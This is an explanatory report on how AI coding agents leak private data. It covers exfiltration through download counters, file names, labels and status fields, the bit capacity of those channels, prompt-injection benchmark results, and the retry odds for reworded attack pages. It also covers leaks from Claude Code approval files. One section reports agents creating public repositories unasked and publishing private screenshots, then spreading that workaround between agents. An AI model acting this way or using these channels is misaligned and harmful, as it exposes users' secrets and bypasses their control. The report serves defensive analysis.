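When the record came out on 23 June, the US cybersecurity agency CISA marked the flaw as having no known exploitation. Watchstack links to a public demonstration of the flaw, so anyone still running an old version has less reason to count on it being little known.

### Approving a domain, a path or an account

Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54316* traces the flaw to the approval of Hugging Face's domain without any restriction on the path, the part of a web address after the site's name. Hugging Face publishes its documentation under one path and its users' repositories under others. Anthropic presumably wanted Claude to read the documentation, but approving the domain also let it fetch anything a stranger had uploaded.

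| What the harness approves | What Claude can fetch without asking | Could the attacker's repositories receive a signal? |
|---|---|---|
| The whole domain | Everything on Hugging Face | Yes |
| The documentation path | Pages that Hugging Face publishes | No |
| Chosen accounts | Models from publishers on the list | No, unless the attacker controls a listed account |

Limiting Claude to approved accounts still lets it raise the download counts on their models, and an attacker can watch those counts too. One more download is very hard to notice on a popular model that thousands of people download every day. The attacker's own repositories work well as signals because nobody else uses them. An approved publisher's least popular models might get almost as few downloads, so limiting Claude to the documentation is safer.

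On Hugging Face, a repository's address begins with the name of the account that owns it, so a harness can check the path to restrict which accounts an agent reaches. But a path rule would have allowed the uploads in Rehberger's attack, because only the key showed whose account they went to. A Google document's address contains a long identifier and no owner's name, so the harness would have to query Google to find out who owns the document or who can read it.

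Path rules also take more work. Somebody has to find out which parts of each of the 98 sites its owner controls, and update the rules when a site moves its pages. The harness has to apply the rules again after any redirect, since an approved page might redirect to an unapproved one on the same site.

Users get more approval prompts under the new rule. A developer who wants to use a model from a small research group would have to approve the request for the model's settings, which Claude could fetch without asking under the old rule. In an unattended pipeline, nobody can approve the request, so it fails. These drawbacks are justified in a workflow that holds credentials and reads issues from strangers. On a developer's own machine, where Claude reads no untrusted text, the extra prompts protect against much less.

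Meged wants harnesses to recheck whether something is safe when they use it, because an earlier decision may no longer hold. For example, a command that only reads files can still cause a leak if a later step publishes its output. He told Help Net Security that Anthropic's fixes weren't lazy, but that each one showed him where to look next. The three leaks support his view, because Anthropic kept blocking ways to send data out while the credentials stayed readable, and about 98 approved sites offered many possible routes.

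### Names that people can see without opening the file

An agent that creates a file usually also names it, and the name may have more readers than the contents. On a Unix file server, for example, permission to list a folder is separate from permission to open the files in it, so someone with only the first permission can see every name.

Suppose the building firm keeps its project files on such a server. Nadia asks her assistant for a private summary of the bid, and the assistant saves it so that only she and Owen can open it. It calls the file "School bid summary, £4.2 million", because a good title describes what is in the document. Leo, the electrical contractor, can list the folder to find his drawings. He can't open the summary, but the file name shows him the £4.2 million figure. Nobody planted any instructions in this case.

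A reader-set check on the contents would allow this write. To catch the leak, the software has to treat the name as a separate destination. If $y$ is what the assistant produced from the bid spreadsheet, the two conditions are

$$R(\text{contents}) \subseteq R(y) \quad \text{and} \quad R(\text{name}) \subseteq R(y)$$

Only Nadia and Owen may read the spreadsheet, so $R(y)$ contains just those two. The contents pass, but the file name fails because Leo can see it.

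File names also spread through notifications and logs. When someone shares a document or mentions a colleague in it, many platforms send an email that includes the title, and the email keeps that title even if somebody later renames the file. Google's audit log for Drive also records titles, so an administrator who has no access to a document may still see what it is called. If a firm sends its logs to an outside monitoring company, the staff there can see the titles too.

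Coding agents also choose names for branches, which are separate lines of changes in a repository. Anyone who can read the repository can list its branches. If the agent opens a pull request from a branch, the branch's name stays on the pull request's page even after someone deletes the branch. Build pipeline logs commonly contain branch and file names, and outsiders may be able to read those logs if the repository is public.

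*Security Risks*, part of an unofficial guide to working with agents, lists file names and commit messages (the notes that accompany changes to code) as places where an agent could hide data, but gives no example of a theft. None of the leaks from the Pacman repository to GitLost relied on file names. The agents had little reason to use them, since they could write a comment, a description or a whole file. File names would become more attractive to an attacker if companies restricted those larger fields but not names.

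Labels and status fields hold less data than names but can have just as many readers. A help desk may let customers see whether their ticket is open, waiting or resolved. An agent restricted to writing internal notes could then still leak a little data to the customer if it can change the status. Removing a label afterwards may not help. GitHub, for example, shows the history of label changes on the issue's page.

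### How much a small field can carry

If a field has $L$ characters and each can be any of $A$ symbols, it can carry at most

$$C = L \log_2 A$$

bits. For a single choice from a list, $L$ is 1 and $A$ is the number of options. This gives three very different results:

- A name of 255 characters over 64 symbols carries $255 \times 6 = 1{,}530$ bits.
- One label out of 32 carries $\log_2 32 = 5$ bits.
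- One of 64 counters carries $\log_2 64 = 6$ bits.

The table compares these with three secrets. The firm's bid takes 24 bits, and a 40-character API key takes about 238. A 2,000-word document has about 12,000 characters, or 96,000 bits at eight bits each, although compression might reduce that to about a third.

| Field | To leak the bid | To leak the key | To leak the document |
|---|---|---|---|
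| Long file name | 1 name | 1 name | 63 names |
| One label out of 32 | 5 labels | 48 labels | 19,200 labels |
| One of 64 counters | 4 fetches | 40 fetches | 16,000 fetches |

Download counters are therefore practical for stealing a key but not a document. At one fetch every ten seconds, or 0.6 bits per second, stealing the key would take less than seven minutes. The Orange Book accepted that rate in most settings as long as the system could audit the channel.

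A file name with 255 random characters would attract attention, but a name made of ordinary words can also carry a lot of data. Four words picked from a list of 1,000 carry about 40 bits, so six such names are enough for the key. Labels can carry more if the agent is allowed to apply several to one issue. With 32 labels, each either on or off, one issue carries up to 32 bits, and eight issues could hold the key.

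The number of bits doesn't show how much a leak matters. If Leo already knows that the bid is between £3 million and £5 million, one label out of 32 can narrow it to a range of £62,500, which might be precise enough for a rival bidder.

### Limits on names, labels and counters

The simplest control for names is to have software generate them. If the assistant's summary gets a random number as its name, the name can't contain the price. The drawback is that the user has to open each file or search the contents to find the one she wants. A better compromise is to build the name from the user's request, such as "Summary of site notes", plus the date. Software can set that name before the agent reads anything private. Nadia would still have to keep the price out of her request, and the agent could still leak a little information through its choice of whether to create a file.

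Fixed choices work well for labels and statuses. They limit each write to a few bits, but users lose the explanation a free-text field would give, and an unusual problem may fit none of the categories. If the label has to be public, a separate model given only the public issue can choose it. The label then reveals nothing private, however many times the model applies one. The label will sometimes be less accurate, because that model has no access to private information, such as a fix already in the company's private code.

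If an agent has to choose what to write after reading private data, limiting the number of writes caps how much it can leak. An agent that may apply five labels a day, each from a list of 32, can leak 25 bits a day, so leaking the 238-bit key would take ten days. If the company replaces the key every week, the attacker gets at most 175 bits and still has far too many possibilities to try. But the agent could still leak the entire bid in one day. The limit also has to apply across runs, unlike GitHub's per-run caps, because someone who can open more issues may be able to start more runs. Five labels a day would be far too few for a busy project, since every issue after the fifth would have to wait until the next day or for a person to label it.

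The equivalent for counters is a limit on fetches. With ten fetches per run, an agent could leak 60 bits, so leaking the key would take four runs. Developers would notice this limit quickly, because an agent may need dozens of pages to learn how to use an unfamiliar library. Limiting only requests to repositories that few people use would interfere less, but the harness would need a way to recognise those repositories.

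A site can also slow the leak, though not stop it, by delaying or rounding its counts. If Hugging Face updated all its public counts once a day, Meged's attack would leak one character a day, and a 40-character key would take 40 days. An attacker with many more repositories could avoid some of this delay by using different repositories for different positions in the key. Rounding to the nearest hundred would hide most single downloads, but not one that pushed the count past a rounding point, and the attacker could add downloads to bring a count close to such a point.

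Delaying or rounding download counts also makes them less useful to honest people. A one-day delay would bother few publishers, although someone who has just released a model may want to see right away whether anyone is using it. Rounding is worse for small publishers, because a model with 30 downloads would appear to have none. A company that uses Claude Code can't make Hugging Face delay or round its counts, so it has to restrict what the agent fetches or keep the key where the agent can't read it.

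## How far models and approving users can be relied on, 2024 to 2026

Limiting tokens, checking readers and staging writes are precautions against a model that may follow planted instructions. A company could skip them and give its agents broad access if models reliably ignored such instructions, or if users rejected every write that would reach the wrong readers. Researchers have tested models against planted instructions for years. Two large leaks that came to light in late 2026 give some idea of what happens when users approve commands or leave agents to work alone.

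### What AgentDojo measures

*Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025) describes how AgentDojo works, the 2024 benchmark that Costa and colleagues used to test FIDES. Each of its four suites has a simulated environment, such as a bank account or a mailbox, with places where a tester can insert text. The tester pairs a user task, which is an ordinary request, with an injection task, which is something an attacker wants, then plants the attacker's instructions and runs the agent. AgentDojo has 97 user tasks and 629 pairs.

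It measures how many tasks the agent completes when nobody is attacking, how many it completes under attack without harmful side effects, and how often the attacker succeeds.

Some of the banking tasks are write-then-read leaks. The planted text is an instruction to send the attacker a payment with private information in the description. The agent contacts only the user's bank, but the attacker could read the description on a bank statement.

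AgentDojo is now mainly of historical interest as a test of whether models resist attacks. Its best-known attack is a fixed message that addresses the model by name and claims to come from the user. The text is public and developers have had two years to train their models on it, so a model that ignores this message may still follow a new one.

### Passwords and other personal data

Alizadeh and colleagues tested whether an agent would leak personal data it encountered during a task. They added four attacks to AgentDojo's banking suite, each an instruction to email some of the user's details to the attacker, and tried each attack with all 16 user tasks on six models.

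| What the planted text requested | What leaked |
|---|---|
| Personal details but no password | Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked data in 93% of tests and Llama 4 in 55% |
| A password and one other detail | Only GPT-3.5 Turbo (18.75%) and Llama 4 (12.5%) leaked the password |
| A password and two other details | Every model except GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 leaked some passwords |
| Only a password | Nothing, except from Llama 4 |

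Across the four attacks, most models leaked something in about 20% of tests, and Llama 4 did so in 40%. The samples are small. A rate of 18.75%, for example, is three tasks out of 16.

Most of the models were much less likely to leak passwords than other data, which Alizadeh and colleagues attribute to safety training. This gives the building firm little protection, because its bid is more like an account balance than a password. Nothing about the figure £4.2 million shows that it is confidential, and the same is true of a customer's address or a private README.

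In a larger test with 48 tasks, attacks succeeded about 15% of the time, and none of AgentDojo's built-in defences stopped all of them. The agent was most likely to leak data when the user's task already involved extracting data or authorising something, because the attack resembled that task. An assistant that summarises documents for other people faces a similar risk.

### The same leak in different words

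*The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) tested how much an attack's wording matters. The researchers gave an agent a fake access token and asked it to summarise a web page. Its instructions forbade it to show the token to the user or to send it anywhere except one trusted site. The agent made one decision, whether to post data to a web address or finish. Its tools only recorded what it tried to do, so nothing left the machine.

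The researchers first tried ten ordinary kinds of attack, including direct orders, hidden text and fake policies. All 200 trials failed against GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They then wrote pages that never asked for a secret. Some presented the token as a routine technical part of the request, and others made the attacker's site look like the trusted one. GPT-4o leaked the token in 40% of these trials, and in every trial with two of the pages. An identical run gave 32%, so 40% is only a rough figure. Four of the other five models also leaked far more often with these pages than under the ordinary attacks. The exception, Mistral, had already leaked the token in 26% of the ordinary attacks.

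Instructing GPT-4o to keep the token secret made almost no difference. When Rahman and Kim removed the instructions, the leak rate rose from 32% to 38%, which is within the variation between runs. They concluded that the model had treated the planted text as part of the job and hadn't recognised the result as a disclosure, rather than being persuaded to break a rule. In GitLost, a small change of wording also got past GitHub's guardrails.

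### Why an average rate misleads

Rahman and Kim then rewrote one of the two most successful pages in five ways and tried each version ten times. Success rates ranged from 0% to 100% and averaged 52%. Because an attacker can try again, a company's risk can be higher than that average.

Let $p_i$ be the success rate of wording $i$. If an attacker picks $k$ of the five wordings at random and tries each once, the probability of at least one success is

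$$P_k = 1 - \frac{1}{\binom{5}{k}} \sum_{|T|=k}\ \prod_{i \in T} (1-p_i)$$

where the sum covers every possible choice $T$ of $k$ wordings. The published figures imply that two wordings always worked, one worked six times in ten and two never worked.

| Wordings tried | Choices that include one that always worked | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 5 | 52% |
| 2 | 7 of 10 | 82% |
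| 3 | 9 of 10 | 96% |
| 4 | 5 of 5 | 100% |

An attacker who tries three wordings can fail only by picking the one that works 60% of the time and the two useless ones. That happens one time in ten, and the attacker then fails 40% of the time, so the overall chance of failure is 4%.

If all five wordings had worked 52% of the time, the average would have been the same, but at least one of three tries would have succeeded 89% of the time. The attacker would also have had no reliable wording to reuse. Because two of the wordings worked well, an attacker who finds one of them can use it on every agent of the same kind. They may not need any failed attempts on the victim, since they can test on their own copy, as Microsoft believes someone did with a fork of a documentation project.

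Retrying helps attackers even against a very good model. If an agent resists 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who opens 100 issues has a 63% chance of at least one success. Security staff might notice 100 strange issues but are less likely to notice five.

The 96% figure doesn't apply to every attacker, because Rahman and Kim started with a page that they knew worked. They also wrote 13 pages around new ideas, and all 130 trials of those pages failed. A working page is easy to adapt but hard to find by hand, and they didn't test automated searches for new ones.

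### What the tested defences left open

Rahman and Kim tested several defences, some on GPT-4o and others on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model.

| Defence | Model | Leaks with reworded pages | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ban on passing on the token "in any form" | GPT-4o | 0% | Leaks returned in 49% of trials when the ban listed specific actions without that phrase |
| SecAlign, which trains a model to ignore planted instructions | Llama | 32.5% | Attacks that look like part of the task |
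| Web text in a separate input channel | Llama | 38.8% | The same attacks |
| A filter that looks for the token in outgoing text | GPT-4o | 0% for forms it could decode | One form it couldn't decode leaked every time |
| A list of permitted sites | Llama | 0% | Any leak through a permitted site |
| A planner that never sees the page and a reader that never sees the token | Llama | 0% | Tasks where the plan depends on the page |

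Without any defence, the same Llama agent leaked in 21.2% of trials. The results vary too much between runs to show that SecAlign or the separate channel increased leakage, but neither prevented it. SecAlign did work against a standard attack it was meant to stop, so a faulty installation probably doesn't explain the result.

A separate model that only looked for planted instructions did much better. It flagged them in all 80 trials across eight pages and raised no false alarms on clean pages. However, its prompt described the behaviour it had to find, and Rahman and Kim call the result an upper bound.

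They prefer checking where the data goes to checking what the text looks like. For a shared surface, the equivalent of their list of permitted sites is a check on who can read the particular page or folder.

Results for finished products look better. Rahman and Kim tried some of their pages on ChatGPT itself, and the secret didn't appear in its reply in any of the 48 valid trials. That sample can't rule out a leak rate as high as 7.4%, and they couldn't tell whether the model or something around it had stopped the attacks. They also didn't look for the secret anywhere except the reply, or connect an app where ChatGPT could write. In the test that Anthropic commissioned and Willison described in August 2026, every attack on three newer Claude models also failed. Current models may leak less often than GPT-4o did, but these results don't justify giving an agent both private data and access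 to a public comment box.

### What a leak test should record

Alizadeh and colleagues looked for emails to the attacker, and Rahman and Kim looked for web requests and replies. *Silent Egress* relies on a server that collects whatever the agent sends to the attacker, so a run that left the secret in a shared document would count as safe. In 480 runs with a small open model, the attack worked about 89% of the time, and checks on the agent's final answer missed 95% of the successful attacks. *Silent Egress* lists database writes among the side effects that such checks miss.

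A test for write-then-read leaks should look at the platform from the attacker's account. For the building firm, a tester could do the following:

1. Log in with Leo's permissions and save everything he can see, including file names, earlier versions, comments, labels and counts.
2. Run Nadia's assistant and save Leo's view again.
3. Share the parent folder with Leo, as might happen weeks later, and save his view once more.
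4. Restore the original files, change the bid from £4.2 million to £3.7 million, and repeat.

Let $V$ be everything Leo can see after a run. The assistant leaks information about the bid if

$$P(V \mid \text{bid} = 4.2) \neq P(V \mid \text{bid} = 3.7)$$

A model may word its summary differently each time, so the test compares probabilities and needs many runs with each figure. This takes longer than searching for "4.2 million", but it can also detect an encoded figure or a signal in a file name. It works only for the surfaces the tester remembers to include.

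The tester should also run the assistant without any planted text. Rahman and Kim counted an attack as successful only if the agent leaked the token on the poisoned page but not on a clean one. This isolates the effect of the planted text, but it excludes agents that leak in both cases.

### What a user approves

Approval prompts can help if the user reads the request and knows what data it contains and who can read the destination. A user who sees that an agent is about to publish her salary will probably refuse. Anthropic asks Claude Code's users to review suggested commands before approving them, and warns that no system is completely immune to attack.

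People don't always follow that advice. A security specialist describes on the ironPeak blog how he glanced at each prompt for half a second and allowed it, then found that he had published his own passwords. This is one person's account, so it doesn't show how often people approve requests unread. But the problem already has a name, "approval fatigue", and Claude Code has a button to relieve it.

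According to Lakera's *your ai coding assistant just shipped your api keys*, the "Yes, and don't ask again" button saves the exact command, and Claude doesn't ask about it again. GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* shows an example of the saved rules, which contain commands and a web address but don't specify who can read the result.

This matters when the data or the readers change. Suppose Nadia's assistant asks to copy a file called "summary" to the site folder. On Monday the file lists delivery times, so she approves the command permanently. On Tuesday the assistant puts the bid in a file with the same name and runs the same command, and she doesn't see a prompt. She also wouldn't see one if the file still held only delivery times but someone had opened the folder to the public.

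A better approval prompt would show Nadia that Leo can read the folder but not the spreadsheet the summary came from. The software would have to compare who can read each one, and could then request her approval only when the two lists differ.

### How approvals exposed passwords

Claude Code saves permanent approvals in a settings file in the project's folder. If an approved command contains a password, the file contains it too. Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026) reports that the security company Apiiro searched GitHub for public copies of this file in early November 2026 and found 104,185, of which 1,122 held at least one real secret.

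These 1,122 files contained 1,379 different secrets, according to iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets*. The secrets included 379 database passwords and 122 Supabase service-role keys, which bypass row-level security. Some reports give a total of 2,539 because they also count secrets in older versions of the file, settings that teams share on purpose and saved conversations with agents. Apiiro didn't test whether the secrets still worked, but one organisation confirmed that its key did.

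This leak doesn't require an attacker to plant anything, so a model that resists every planted instruction would not prevent it. The user approves a command, Claude Code saves it to a file along with any password it contains, and someone commits the file to a repository that is public or later becomes public. iTnews reports that Apiiro reproduced the behaviour with two current models and blamed Claude Code instead of the model.

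When Claude Code creates the file, it tries to keep it private by adding it to a list of files that Git, the version control system, ignores on that computer. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* explains that this list doesn't travel with the project, so it gives no protection if someone copies the project to another machine. It also gives no protection if the file is already in the repository.

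Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code at Anthropic, argued that people must have created the exposed files by hand, since Claude Code excludes the ones it creates. The evidence is against him. Claude co-authored the commit that changed the file in 539 of 1,105 affected repositories. According to Infobae, GitGuardian, another security company, checked about 3,000 cases and found that every secret was in a rule of exactly the form the approval prompt writes. Cherny also said his team was looking into ways to prevent the leaks.

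GitGuardian made its own count, which covers everything people uploaded from January 2025 to 7 November 2026, including files they later deleted. It found 31,088 credentials, and 5,343 of them worked when it detected them. The monthly number fell from 12,535 in April 2026 to 959 in October, and GitGuardian doesn't know why.

The files also turn up outside GitHub. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports that Lakera checked about 46,500 published software packages and found the settings file in 428 of them. Of those files, 33 contained working credentials.

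### Screenshots in public repositories

In the other leak, agents deliberately published private images without being told to. *PixelLeak*, a September 2026 report by Glow, which sells security for AI on employees' computers, describes more than 13,000 internal screenshots from over 300 organisations. One set, from a manufacturer, showed a utility company's billing records.

Developers had asked their agents to change how a program looked and to show reviewers screenshots from before and after. People could attach images to a pull request in a browser, but GitHub's command-line tool, which the agents used, had no such option. Many agents therefore put the images in a public repository and linked to them.

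Glow reproduced this with Claude Code running Opus 5. A developer working on a Minesweeper game in a private repository asked the agent for a new header colour and wanted to see the result. According to the agent's recorded reasoning, images stored in the private repository would appear broken to reviewers, and the repository was supposed to contain only the game's one file. The agent then created a public repository for the screenshots. The one-file limit made this workaround more likely, so the test shows how the leak happens but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

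The agent did think about who could see the images, but it checked only that the reviewers could. If $y$ is the screenshots and $d$ the new repository, it made sure that

$$\text{reviewers} \subseteq R(d)$$

and never checked that

$$R(d) \subseteq R(y)$$

The workaround also spread between agents. At one software company, more than a dozen agents saved it as a skill (a set of reusable instructions) within a week. They uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings, some showing features still months from release.

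The companies' security teams missed the leak partly because 93% of the cases involved repositories under employees' own usernames. Glow also warns that scanners read text but not images. Mynavi News' *AIエージェントがスクショ1万3000枚を公開リポジトリにアップロード* (2026) points out that Glow hasn't explained how it found and counted the images or whether outsiders took any.

GitHub added an image-attachment option to its command-line tool on 1 September. That removes the original reason for the workaround, but an agent with the old skill may keep using the workaround until someone deletes the skill. The option also doesn't work on GitHub Enterprise Server, the version that companies run themselves.

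Glow advises security teams to configure agents not to work unattended, as quoted in Help Net Security's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*. A developer could then refuse when an agent asks to create a public repository. However, developers would also see more prompts, which would give them more reason to press "don't ask again".

### Why filtering incoming text isn't enough

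Filters on strangers' text, such as GitHub's lockdown mode, wouldn't have stopped either leak, because no stranger wrote anything.

| Control | Passwords in settings files | Screenshots in public repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on incoming text | No effect | No effect |
| Secret scanning | Two popular scanners together caught 907 of the 1,122 files | No effect if the scanner reads only text |
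| Rule against uploading the settings file | Stops new copies | No effect |
| Token that can't create repositories | No effect | Stops the agent from making a new public one |
| Check on who can read the destination | Stops it if it covers every upload | Stops it if it covers employees' own accounts |

The scanners missed 215 files because a password inside a command often looks like an ordinary word. GitLab offers a rule that rejects the settings file by name, which works without detecting the password. But the rule checks only files that someone is adding, so a team has to remove existing copies first.

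A check on readers is the only control in the table that could stop both leaks, but it has to run wherever the agent can write. GitHub's staged writes wouldn't have covered the screenshots, because the agents ran outside that system and used the developers' own logins. The check would have to run on each developer's computer, or GitHub would have to recognise a company's private images when they arrive in an employee's personal account.
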